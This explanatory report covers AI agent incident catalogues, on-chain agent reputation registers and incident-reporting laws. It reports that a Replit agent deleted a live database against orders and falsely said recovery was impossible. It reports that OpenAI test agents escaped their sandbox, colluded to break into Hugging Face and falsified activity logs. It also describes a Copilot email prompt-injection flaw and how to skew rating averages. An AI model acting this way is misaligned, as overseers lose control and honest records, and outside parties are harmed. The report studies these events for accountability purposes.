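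Public catalogues are most likely to include dramatic failures with articulate, English-speaking victims. A chatbot's shocking reply can go viral within hours, but an accounting agent that pays the wrong supplier every few months may never make the news, and its owner may blame human error. Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event that anyone would report.

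Catalogues can miss failures that official sources have published. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) reports 20 trading errors since 2010 that it attributes to AI-driven systems, all found by searching financial regulators' websites. None of the 20 appeared in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC or two other catalogues.

The biggest gap in public catalogues is probably incidents inside AI companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed records of their own systems' failures but have little incentive to share them. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, September 2026) relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other AI companies. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and the definition of an incident was probably much broader than a public catalogue's, so the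 figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the public sees only a small part of the incidents that developers see.

Trends in the catalogues are hard to interpret because reporting changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that reports rise when AI attracts more attention, but that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The number of entries could therefore fall even as failures increase.

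### How the Agent Incident Registry decides what counts

The Agent Incident Registry is the catalogue most closely related to AI agents. It covers events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, including those involving self-driving cars and other robots as well as software agents. It leaves out deepfakes, biased outputs and most cases where someone merely persuaded a chatbot to produce forbidden text.

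For *The Agent Incident Registry*, curators searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicate reports of the same events, leaving 487 records.

Every record needs at least one source that the curators have opened and a word-for-word quotation that supports the claim. The curators set aside another 52 leads that didn't meet this standard. The rule prevents them from relying on rumours, but a quotation proves only that someone made a claim. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and another person checked them all. Because the checker could see the first curator's labels, nobody knows how often two people labelling separately would have agreed.

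The registry's most useful feature is that it separates realised harm from demonstrated weakness. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything in it. The registry treats this as a demonstrated weakness because there was no documented harm to a customer. A company deciding whether to use Copilot should care about the flaw, but counting it alongside a real theft would be misleading.

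The proportion of records with realised harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, or attempted attack, in the real world | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
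| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

*The Agent Incident Registry* then narrows the list to the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes robots, driverless cars and cases in which a person acted on an AI's bad advice. Of these records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Most of the rest describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was known to have exploited them.

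The 24% depends on which sources supply records as well as on how agents behave, so it can't be read as the chance that an agent will cause harm. Embrace the Red, a security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without them, the share rises to 81 of 261, or 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 67 of 166, or 40%.

For a similar reason, the registry can't show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous, though it may well do so. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents, but most of the records about assistants come from researchers reporting vulnerabilities, while most of those about fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and failures. In the full catalogue, giving each group the same mix of record types brings the shares to 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous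 agents.

### Why the registry doesn't rank vendors

The registry has no exposure data, so its curators refuse to calculate failure rates. They also have no comparable records of successes, because people rarely publish cases such as a safeguard stopping an agent from deleting a file.

Ranking vendors by number of entries would also be misleading, because a company that invites researchers to look for weaknesses and lets them publish the results will collect more entries than one that threatens to sue them. Buyers who chose the vendor with the fewest entries might be choosing the most secretive one. The Agent Incident Registry website carries the warning "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", but it also lets readers filter the records by vendor, so they can still make a ranking in a few minutes.

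A buyer would learn more by reading a product's entries and asking the vendor what has changed since. But in 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard worked.

### Who runs the catalogues

*The Agent Incident Registry* has five authors, all employed by the software company Anaconda. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products and is named in the registry's copyright notice. The paper declares this as a conflict of interest. It also mentions a planned process for correcting entries independently of the employer, but this wasn't operating when the curators finalised the data.

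A security company benefits when customers worry about agents, so it has a motive to include doubtful cases and describe them dramatically. The evidence rule and the separation of real harm from demonstrations both help prevent this. The company might also treat its own customers or competitors differently from everyone else, which would be worse. There is no sign that Anaconda has done this, but an official register of agents should be run by an organization that doesn't sell related services to the register's readers, just as FINRA doesn't sell investment advice to the people who read BrokerCheck.

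Other catalogues have similar ties. Oso sells access-control software and publishes a register of agent failures, which its head of marketing announced in *Introducing Agents Gone Rogue*. The non-profit behind the AI Incident Database has sought money from AI safety and compliance firms. The database's *Funding the AIID* offers partners "direct input into the development of the database". Maintaining a catalogue takes money and many hours of work, and companies that sell protection against AI failures are among the few with a commercial reason to pay for it.

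### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back.

Lemkin described all this on the social network X as it happened, and the press soon reported it. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He also said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent could not destroy live data during development.

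The event is now record AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry. The registry classes the agent as semi-autonomous because Lemkin gave it the task but it ran the destructive commands without asking him to approve each one. The registry also classes the data loss as realised harm.

Lemkin's posts and the press coverage prompted Replit's response. The registry record can't have done so, since the curators add an event only after someone else has published an account of it. An unknown customer who lost the same data might have received a refund and a private apology, with no public promise to change the product.

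The record may still be useful now that the story has left the news. Another company designing a coding agent can find it and check whether its own product keeps draft and live databases apart. A buyer can ask Replit whether the separation works, but should read more than the "realised harm" label, which doesn't show that Lemkin recovered his data or that Replit has since changed the product.

### A test of naming companies: the Gender Shades audits

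The best direct test of whether naming an AI product leads its maker to improve it is several years old and concerns facial analysis rather than agents. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the auditors published the results with the companies' names.

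Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. Error rates for the same group were 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos, compared with 17% at IBM, the worst of the three named companies.

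Publicity probably contributed to the improvement, since three companies fixed the same embarrassing problem in a few months. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which might have improved just as much from a worse starting point, or not at all, so a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible. The auditors had also sent the three companies their results before publication, so it is hard to separate the effect of public naming from that of a private warning. Because the second test used the same photographs as the first, it can't show how much the software improved for people who weren't in them.

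The audit also put every product through the same test and gave each maker an error rate that it could reduce and then advertise. An incident catalogue doesn't provide such a rate. When a company fixes the fault behind an entry, the entry remains, and the company has no number to show that its product is now safer.

Politics and the courts contributed more to later changes in the industry. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, as Allmendinger and colleagues recount.

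### Whether the catalogues change anything

It is hard to find published evidence that a catalogue entry has lost an AI company a sale, raised its insurance premium or prevented a failure from happening again. Neither the AI Incident Database nor the Agent Incident Registry mentions purchasing departments when describing its users. The database lists engineers, researchers, policy specialists and public relations managers, and the registry lists security teams, regulators, insurers and journalists, among others.

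Allmendinger and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how companies respond to incidents. They matched 1,901 incidents with the reports that US-listed companies must file for investors. The companies reported only 33 of these incidents (1.7%). In another 23 cases, a company revised its description of a risk to refer to the technology, product or harm involved. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to say little, so they may have fixed more problems than they mentioned. Allmendinger and colleagues do describe three clear responses, including Meta's closure of face recognition and Cruise's recall of 950 cars, and attribute them to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

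Insurance researchers have begun to use the data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes the AI Incident Database in an index that compares the number of incidents with the use of AI. The index may help insurers understand the market as a whole, but to price a policy for one company's agent, they would need data on that agent's own failures and workload.

The most promising use of incident records is in engineering, where developers can use them to write tests for failures that existing tests miss. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides an instruction in information that an AI agent retrieves. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database, as Replit's did. To learn whether using the records prevents failures,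 researchers would have to compare teams that used them with similar teams that didn't.

A study of American mines suggests how catalogues might have more influence. Christensen and colleagues (2017), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that injuries fell after mine owners had to include their safety records in financial reports, even though the same records were already public elsewhere. As with restaurant grades, putting the information where people were already looking seems to have helped.

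Researchers could use the delay between press coverage of an incident and its entry in a catalogue to measure the catalogue's own effect. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case from Kechi, Kansas, where a police lieutenant had used a licence-plate tracking system to follow his estranged wife. Its source was a local news story from October 2022. With enough late entries like this one, researchers could check whether sales or contract renewals changed when the press reported an incident, when the catalogue added it, or at neither point.

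## ERC-8004: ratings attached to individual AI agents

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for identifying and rating AI agents, gives each agent its own entry and lets clients rate it without going through an editor. Most incident catalogues instead name companies and products, and list a failure only after an editor hears about it. ERC-8004 has been in use since January 2026, making it a rare real-world test of records tied to individual agents. So far, most registered agents offer no service, and most ratings come from accounts that appear to be working together.

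### How the registers work

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. Anyone can read it, and anyone can add to it for a small fee, but nobody can quietly change or delete an old entry. People use it through accounts, which are free to create and don't require a name. Ethereum is one of the best-known blockchains. BNB Smart Chain and Base work much like Ethereum but charge lower fees.

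De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard so that agents from different organisations could find and trust one another without already having a relationship. It defines three registers for each blockchain:

- The identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a file in which its owner describes what it does and how to reach it.
- The feedback register holds clients' ratings. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and the client can add a link to a longer account.
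- The validation register is for independent checks, for example by someone who reruns the agent's work. By mid-May 2026 it had not yet launched on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base.

Suppose a translation agent ruins a contract. The client posts a score of 5 with the label "quality", and the next client's software can read that score before hiring the agent. The first client can withdraw the rating later, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. The agent's owner can reply to the rating but can't remove it.

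A good record can outlast the agent that earned it. The owner can sell an identity together with its ratings. A commenter in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, also pointed out that the identity doesn't record which language model the agent runs on. An owner could switch to a cheaper, worse model and keep the old ratings.

### What the registers contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

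| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
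| Rated agents with no ratings left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents could be hired. Xiong and colleagues found that 3% to 15% had a file listing a service, but they didn't check whether the services worked, so the share of working agents is probably lower. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link to a file. Some owners may have been reserving an identity for later. But about 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same one-line description of a trading agent.

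The registers have grown a great deal since then. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. On two of these blockchains, the registrations do not look like the work of ordinary businesses launching agents. Accounts on BNB Smart Chain had registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which Shen and colleagues think is consistent with people opening many accounts to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, a smaller blockchain, 54 accounts had registered an average of 33.5 agents each.

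The ratings are hard to compare because the standard doesn't set a scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 732 ratings labelled "revenues" average about 1,640, and all 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" are zero, apparently meaning "false". An average of all these ratings would be meaningless. Readers also can't tell from a low score what the agent did wrong unless the reviewer describes it, so the register is a poor source of detail about misconduct.

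Almost no rating comes with evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a type of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, and only 6.2% had. The others may have been real clients, since they could have paid another way, used a free service or posted from a different account. But readers can't tell which ratings came from real clients.

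Reviewers can attach a proof of payment, but the register doesn't check it. On Base, flagged accounts wrote 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

### How the study flagged coordinated reviewers

Since accounts are free, one person can open hundreds and review an agent from all of them. Security researchers call such accounts "Sybils". Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing where accounts got their first coins. A new account is empty, so somebody usually has to send it coins before it can pay its first fee. If account A sent B its first coins, and B then did the same for C, the researchers put all three in one group. They also linked groups across the three blockchains when the same account had funded reviewers on more than one.

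This method can flag innocent people. Many people buy their first coins from an exchange, which sends the coins from its own account. Two strangers who used the same exchange could therefore look like partners. Xiong and colleagues describe excluding accounts that are automated programs, but they don't mention excluding accounts that belong to exchanges. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns, which is fairer than treating every flagged reviewer as a fake.

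The method can also miss fakes. A careful operator could fund each account from a different source, or use one of the excluded programs. One operator on Base used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts were never active again. Xiong and colleagues found this group only by tracing the program's payments back to the person behind them.

Many of the flagged accounts were probably coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single 24-hour period. These made up about 74% of all ratings on that blockchain, and nearly three-quarters of the scores were exactly 70. An automated testing service might post as often, but the group's most common label was "personality" with the sub-label "fragment", which doesn't look like a test result.

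On Ethereum, the flagged ratings seem to have been used to promote agents. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised an agent's average by a median of 11 points, and by 15.9 points if the agent listed a service and so had something to sell. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered averages by a median of 9.1 points. This could be sabotage, but accounts that give almost everyone 70 will also lower the average of any agent that other people rated 90.

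Nobody has shown that these ratings misled a buyer. There was also little money at stake. Among agents on Base with payments the study could trace to them, the median total received was $0.70. Xiong and colleagues stress that this is 259 times the cost of posting a rating, but an agent's past earnings don't show how much a cheat could gain by changing its score. If valuable work depended on the registers, they might attract more careful reviewers, but they would also attract more determined cheats.

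### The price of a false accusation

The feedback register's built-in summary is a plain average, and the software accepts numbers up to 1 followed by 38 zeros, positive or negative. One rating can therefore move any agent's average to any level. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants the average to become t posts the number

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. An attacker could reduce that average to zero by posting a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. But if the agent robbed a client who then honestly rated it 0, its average would fall only to 99.8.

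Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a later draft of the standard, warns that fake reviewers could inflate an agent's reputation. The designers expect other companies to build better scores from the public data, and don't expect anyone to rely on the plain average. The draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, but the registers that launched have neither rule. Advance authorisation would have made false accusations harder, but a dishonest agent could have used it to keep out clients who were likely to complain.

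Even if scores were limited to between 0 and 100, an attacker would need only 171 scores of zero to pull the most-rated agent's average below 90, which would cost about 46 cents at Base's prices. Most agents have only a few ratings, so their averages are even easier to manipulate. Among agents that appear to be rated on a 100-point scale, the typical agent needs only one more score of 100 to reach an average of 90.

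Using the median instead of the average would make an attack more expensive, because the attacker would need roughly as many false ratings as there were genuine ones. For the most-rated agent, these would cost about $4. But the median also hides rare misconduct, since an agent that steals from one client in a hundred and serves the others perfectly has a median score of 100.

A stockbroker can ask an arbitrator to remove a false complaint, but the owner of a falsely accused agent can only reply to the rating or abandon the agent's identity and register a new one. Buyers therefore can't assume that every owner who registers a new identity is hiding real misconduct.

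### When it pays to start again

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on Friedman and Resnick's point about cheap pseudonyms. It models an agent that can either keep serving clients honestly or steal the money they have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. How much business the agent attracts depends on how good its ratings are and how long a record supports them, and a new identity starts with little of either.

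In the model, cheating pays when the one-off gain plus the value of restarting, less the cost of the reset, exceeds the value of continuing honestly. In symbols, it pays when

G + R − C > H.

G is the gain from cheating, R is what the business would be worth under a fresh identity, C is the cost of the reset, and H is what the business is worth if the agent stays honest. R and H include future profits, with later profits counting for less.

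Suppose that continuing honestly is worth $50,000, a fresh identity is worth $42,000 and a reset costs $10. Cheating pays if the gain exceeds

50,000 − 42,000 + 10 = $8,010.

Almost all of that deterrent comes from the $8,000 difference in value between the old identity and the new one. Making registration ten times as expensive would raise the threshold by only $90. Distrust of newcomers would raise it much more. If buyers' distrust reduced the value of a new identity to $10,000, the threshold would rise to $40,010. But as Friedman and Resnick warned, that distrust would also hurt honest newcomers, who would start with a business worth $10,000 instead of $42,000.

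Now suppose the agent has to put down a deposit of $10,000, which it loses if it cheats. The threshold becomes

50,000 − 42,000 + 10 + 10,000 = $18,010.

If cheats were caught only half the time, the deposit would add $5,000 instead of $10,000, and the threshold would be $13,010.

Deposits also cost honest agents money, because the agents can't use the deposited funds for anything else. If the $10,000 could have earned 5% a year, an honest agent loses $500 a year. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the deposit grows with the agent's business, so an established agent has more money tied up than a new one. If tying up this money reduced the value of continuing by $4,000 and the value of restarting by $3,000, the threshold would fall from $18,010 to $17,010. Gatta and colleagues also find that honest agents spend less on quality as the required deposit rises, because extra business becomes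 less profitable.

A better reputation can make cheating more tempting, since clients trust a well-rated agent with more money. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 6 cents for every dollar it handles in each period and could steal 70 cents of that dollar. If it values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, the whole stream of fees is worth

0.06 / (1 − 0.90) = $0.60 per dollar of business.

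Stealing brings in more than that, so in the simplest version of the model, where reputation changes very slowly, the agent is more tempted to steal as it attracts more business. If the agent is more patient and values each period at 95% of the one before, the fees are worth $1.20 and a good reputation makes it more cautious. Buyers shouldn't assume that an agent with an excellent record is safe to trust with a much larger sum.

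The model also suggests that forcing a cheat to start over under a new identity can be better than letting it keep the old one. The cheat loses its whole record if it starts over, but may lose very little if it keeps its identity, like the agent whose average fell from 99.9 to 99.8.

Gatta and colleagues didn't test any of this on real agents. They also assume that somebody weighs up the profits, and in practice that will often be the agent's owner. The model doesn't cover accidents, and an agent that deletes a database by mistake won't become more careful just because its owner has a deposit to lose.

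### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that the register can verify. This would remove most current ratings, including any honest ones from people who used a free service or paid in another way. It would also exclude victims who were never clients, such as someone who received a fraudulent message from an agent.

A fake review can cite a real payment, because an owner can pay their own agent and get the money back. Similar transfers may already inflate payment figures. On 4 December 2025, accounts using one payment system on Base moved about $104,000, but Shen and colleagues found that at least 42% of it passed through accounts that forwarded almost everything they received. Payments also don't always identify the agent. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a particular kind of payment record, 668 pointed to money sent to the same shared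 holding account.

Limiting each reviewer's influence would stop the crudest manipulation, such as the 1,181 ratings that one account on Base gave to a single agent. The limit would have to apply to people instead of accounts, since anyone can open more accounts for free. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by who funded them, but then thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange might have to share a single reviewer's influence. Checking that each reviewer is a separate, real person would be more accurate, but reviewers would have to give up some privacy. A limit would also reduce the influence of a genuine client who has used an agent a thousand times and knows it best.

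A rating system could require deposits from reviewers as well as agents. Xiong and colleagues propose that a rating cost more as its influence grows, perhaps through a deposit that the reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the rating. That would make false accusations expensive, but a client who had lost $20 would be unlikely to risk $100 to warn others. With either kind of deposit, someone must also decide who is telling the truth, and ERC-8004 leaves that decision to others.

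Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, try to limit the damage from false ratings rather than prevent them. In their system, agents state how much money they will risk on one another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these commitments connects the buyer to the seller. If honest agents have agreed to risk a total of $20 on a group of cheats, the cheats can have at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any one time, even if they create 10,000 fake accounts that vouch for one another.

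The system depends on an initial set of trusted agents, and a new seller has to pay one of them to join, so it is less open than ERC-8004. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving an ordinary payment would cost between $0.04 and $0.21. That is reasonable for a $50 job, but the median payment that Shen and colleagues recorded on Base was $0.0012, and approving a payment of that size would cost at least 30 times as much as the payment itself.

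The most direct remedy for identity resets is to tie each agent to a legal person, either a human or a company, that a court can hold responsible. Buyers could then look up the owner's earlier agents, and victims could sue. In the example, if nobody would deal with the owner again, a new identity would be worth nothing and the threshold would rise from $8,010 to $50,010. An owner could still hide behind a relative or a new company, as some trucking firms have done. Honest owners would lose their anonymity, and somebody would have to check their documents and have the power to reject them. De Rossi and colleagues designed the identity register so that no one would have that power.

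## Incident reports to governments and industry bodies

Anyone can post an accusation on ERC-8004, and everyone can read it. The newest AI laws instead require companies to report their most serious failures to officials, who keep most of what they learn confidential. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned about it from the two companies' own statements because the reporting laws were probably too narrow to apply.

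### What California collects and what it publishes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models, and requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, there are four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but all of these things must be true:

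- The model used deception against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The way it did so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A robotaxi company must report a crash that causes just over $1,000 of damage, but an incident in which an AI agent emptied a small firm's bank account would probably not have to be reported.

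According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The 15-day report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the developer learns more, it can amend the report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is free to ignore their reports.

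The public sees very little of these reports. The law exempts them from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or customer can't obtain one by filing a records request. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, using only anonymised and aggregated information.

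If the first summary lists six incidents, six companies may have had one each, or one company may have had all six. A buyer would want to avoid a company with six incidents, but couldn't tell from the summary whether there was one.

Outsiders also can't check whether companies are filing reports at all. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the law a critical first step but says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

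### New York and the European Union

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York's deadline is shorter: the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report, and was then due to take effect at the start of 2027. But a shorter deadline doesn't help with incidents that fall outside the definition.

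The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a broader definition. Its "serious incidents" include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring agent that illegally rejected women might therefore cause a reportable incident in Europe but not in California. As adopted, the Act gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A separate duty, which starts earlier, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay.

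These reports also go to officials, who have to protect confidential information, and the Act doesn't require them to publish a named entry for each incident. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share what it receives with countries outside the bloc that sign confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, an American regulator could learn about a faulty agent from the EU without the agent's customers being told.

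### SAFE and its aviation model

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, published a draft of a voluntary scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the contributors.

SAFE has a much lower threshold than SB 53. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. It would make no difference if the agent had believed it was in a simulation. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed timetable:

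| Who receives the information | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The organisation affected | As soon as possible |
| Customers whose data may be exposed | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in confidence | 4 business days |
| The public, in a preliminary factual report | 30 days |
| An update on repairs | 90 days |

The public report is the weakest part of this timetable because companies would publish it only "when appropriate", and subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects a lawsuit can almost always cite a legal constraint. Each company would publish its own preliminary report, so readers would presumably know which company it was about. The Linux Foundation's announcement does not specify whether SAFE would name companies in its own findings, but it describes the aim as shared learning rather than blame.

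The announcement cites NASA's confidential programme for pilots, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as an example to learn from. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, written by a pilot who once used that system, explains that reporting felt safe because the report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots, instead of to an employer or the aviation regulator. Reporting promptly also brought limited immunity for an unintentional violation. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) adds that pilots must report within ten days to avoid a fine, and that crimes, deliberate violations and accidents don't qualify.

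SAFE offers companies no such immunity. The alliance relies on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and agents from both companies have broken into other organisations' systems.

A company is also in a different position from a pilot. A pilot who admits a mistake to NASA risks only their own career and can describe most of what happened from memory. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an engineer who sees an agent misbehave, and that engineer may fear the employer as well as the regulator. SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, so it is closer to the aviation system in this respect than SAFE is.

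### Reports from outside the company

Many people who find faults in AI systems don't work for the developer. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains that independent researchers lack legal protection when they test these systems and have no shared way to report what they find.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in mid-2026, addresses the second problem. Its creators compared 12 existing systems and found that each asked for different information (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a careful researcher might spend a day or more filling in a dozen forms. With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in a single form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, and chooses which developers, security bodies and incident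 databases receive it.

The reporting tool was still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues described it, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The tool doesn't create a public record by itself. A report becomes public if a recipient such as the AI Incident Database publishes it, so one sent only to the developer may stay private.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

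Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face could describe the attack, but it didn't name the company responsible. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. It had been testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents had escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and no human had told them to attack Hugging Face.

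Lawyers and journalists disagreed about whether SB 53 required a report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the event "did not meet the threshold", which in practice settled the matter.

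On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's software would score the test, whereas early accounts had suggested that they wanted to steal the answers.

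They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the activity logs they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This strengthens the case, relevant to SB 53, that the agents used deception to get round their developer's monitoring. The state had given its view 16 days earlier. As Arnold and Llerena had warned in July, a company may need to investigate an incident to tell whether the law requires a report, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. Falsified logs are also a problem for incident records in general, because an honest company that trusted an agent's own account could file a false report.

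OpenAI shared more than a thousand full transcripts with Wijk and colleagues, and when they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more. But it limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself, and the company's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

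In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misleading the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been transparent since the hack.

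According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state's lawsuit includes an accusation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a state attorney general with subpoena power couldn't get a full list of incidents in the four months after the break-in.

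### What each rule would have made public

None of the rules would have guaranteed the public a full account of the break-in:

| | Would it have covered the break-in? | What the public would have seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, as the definition is the same | Nothing |
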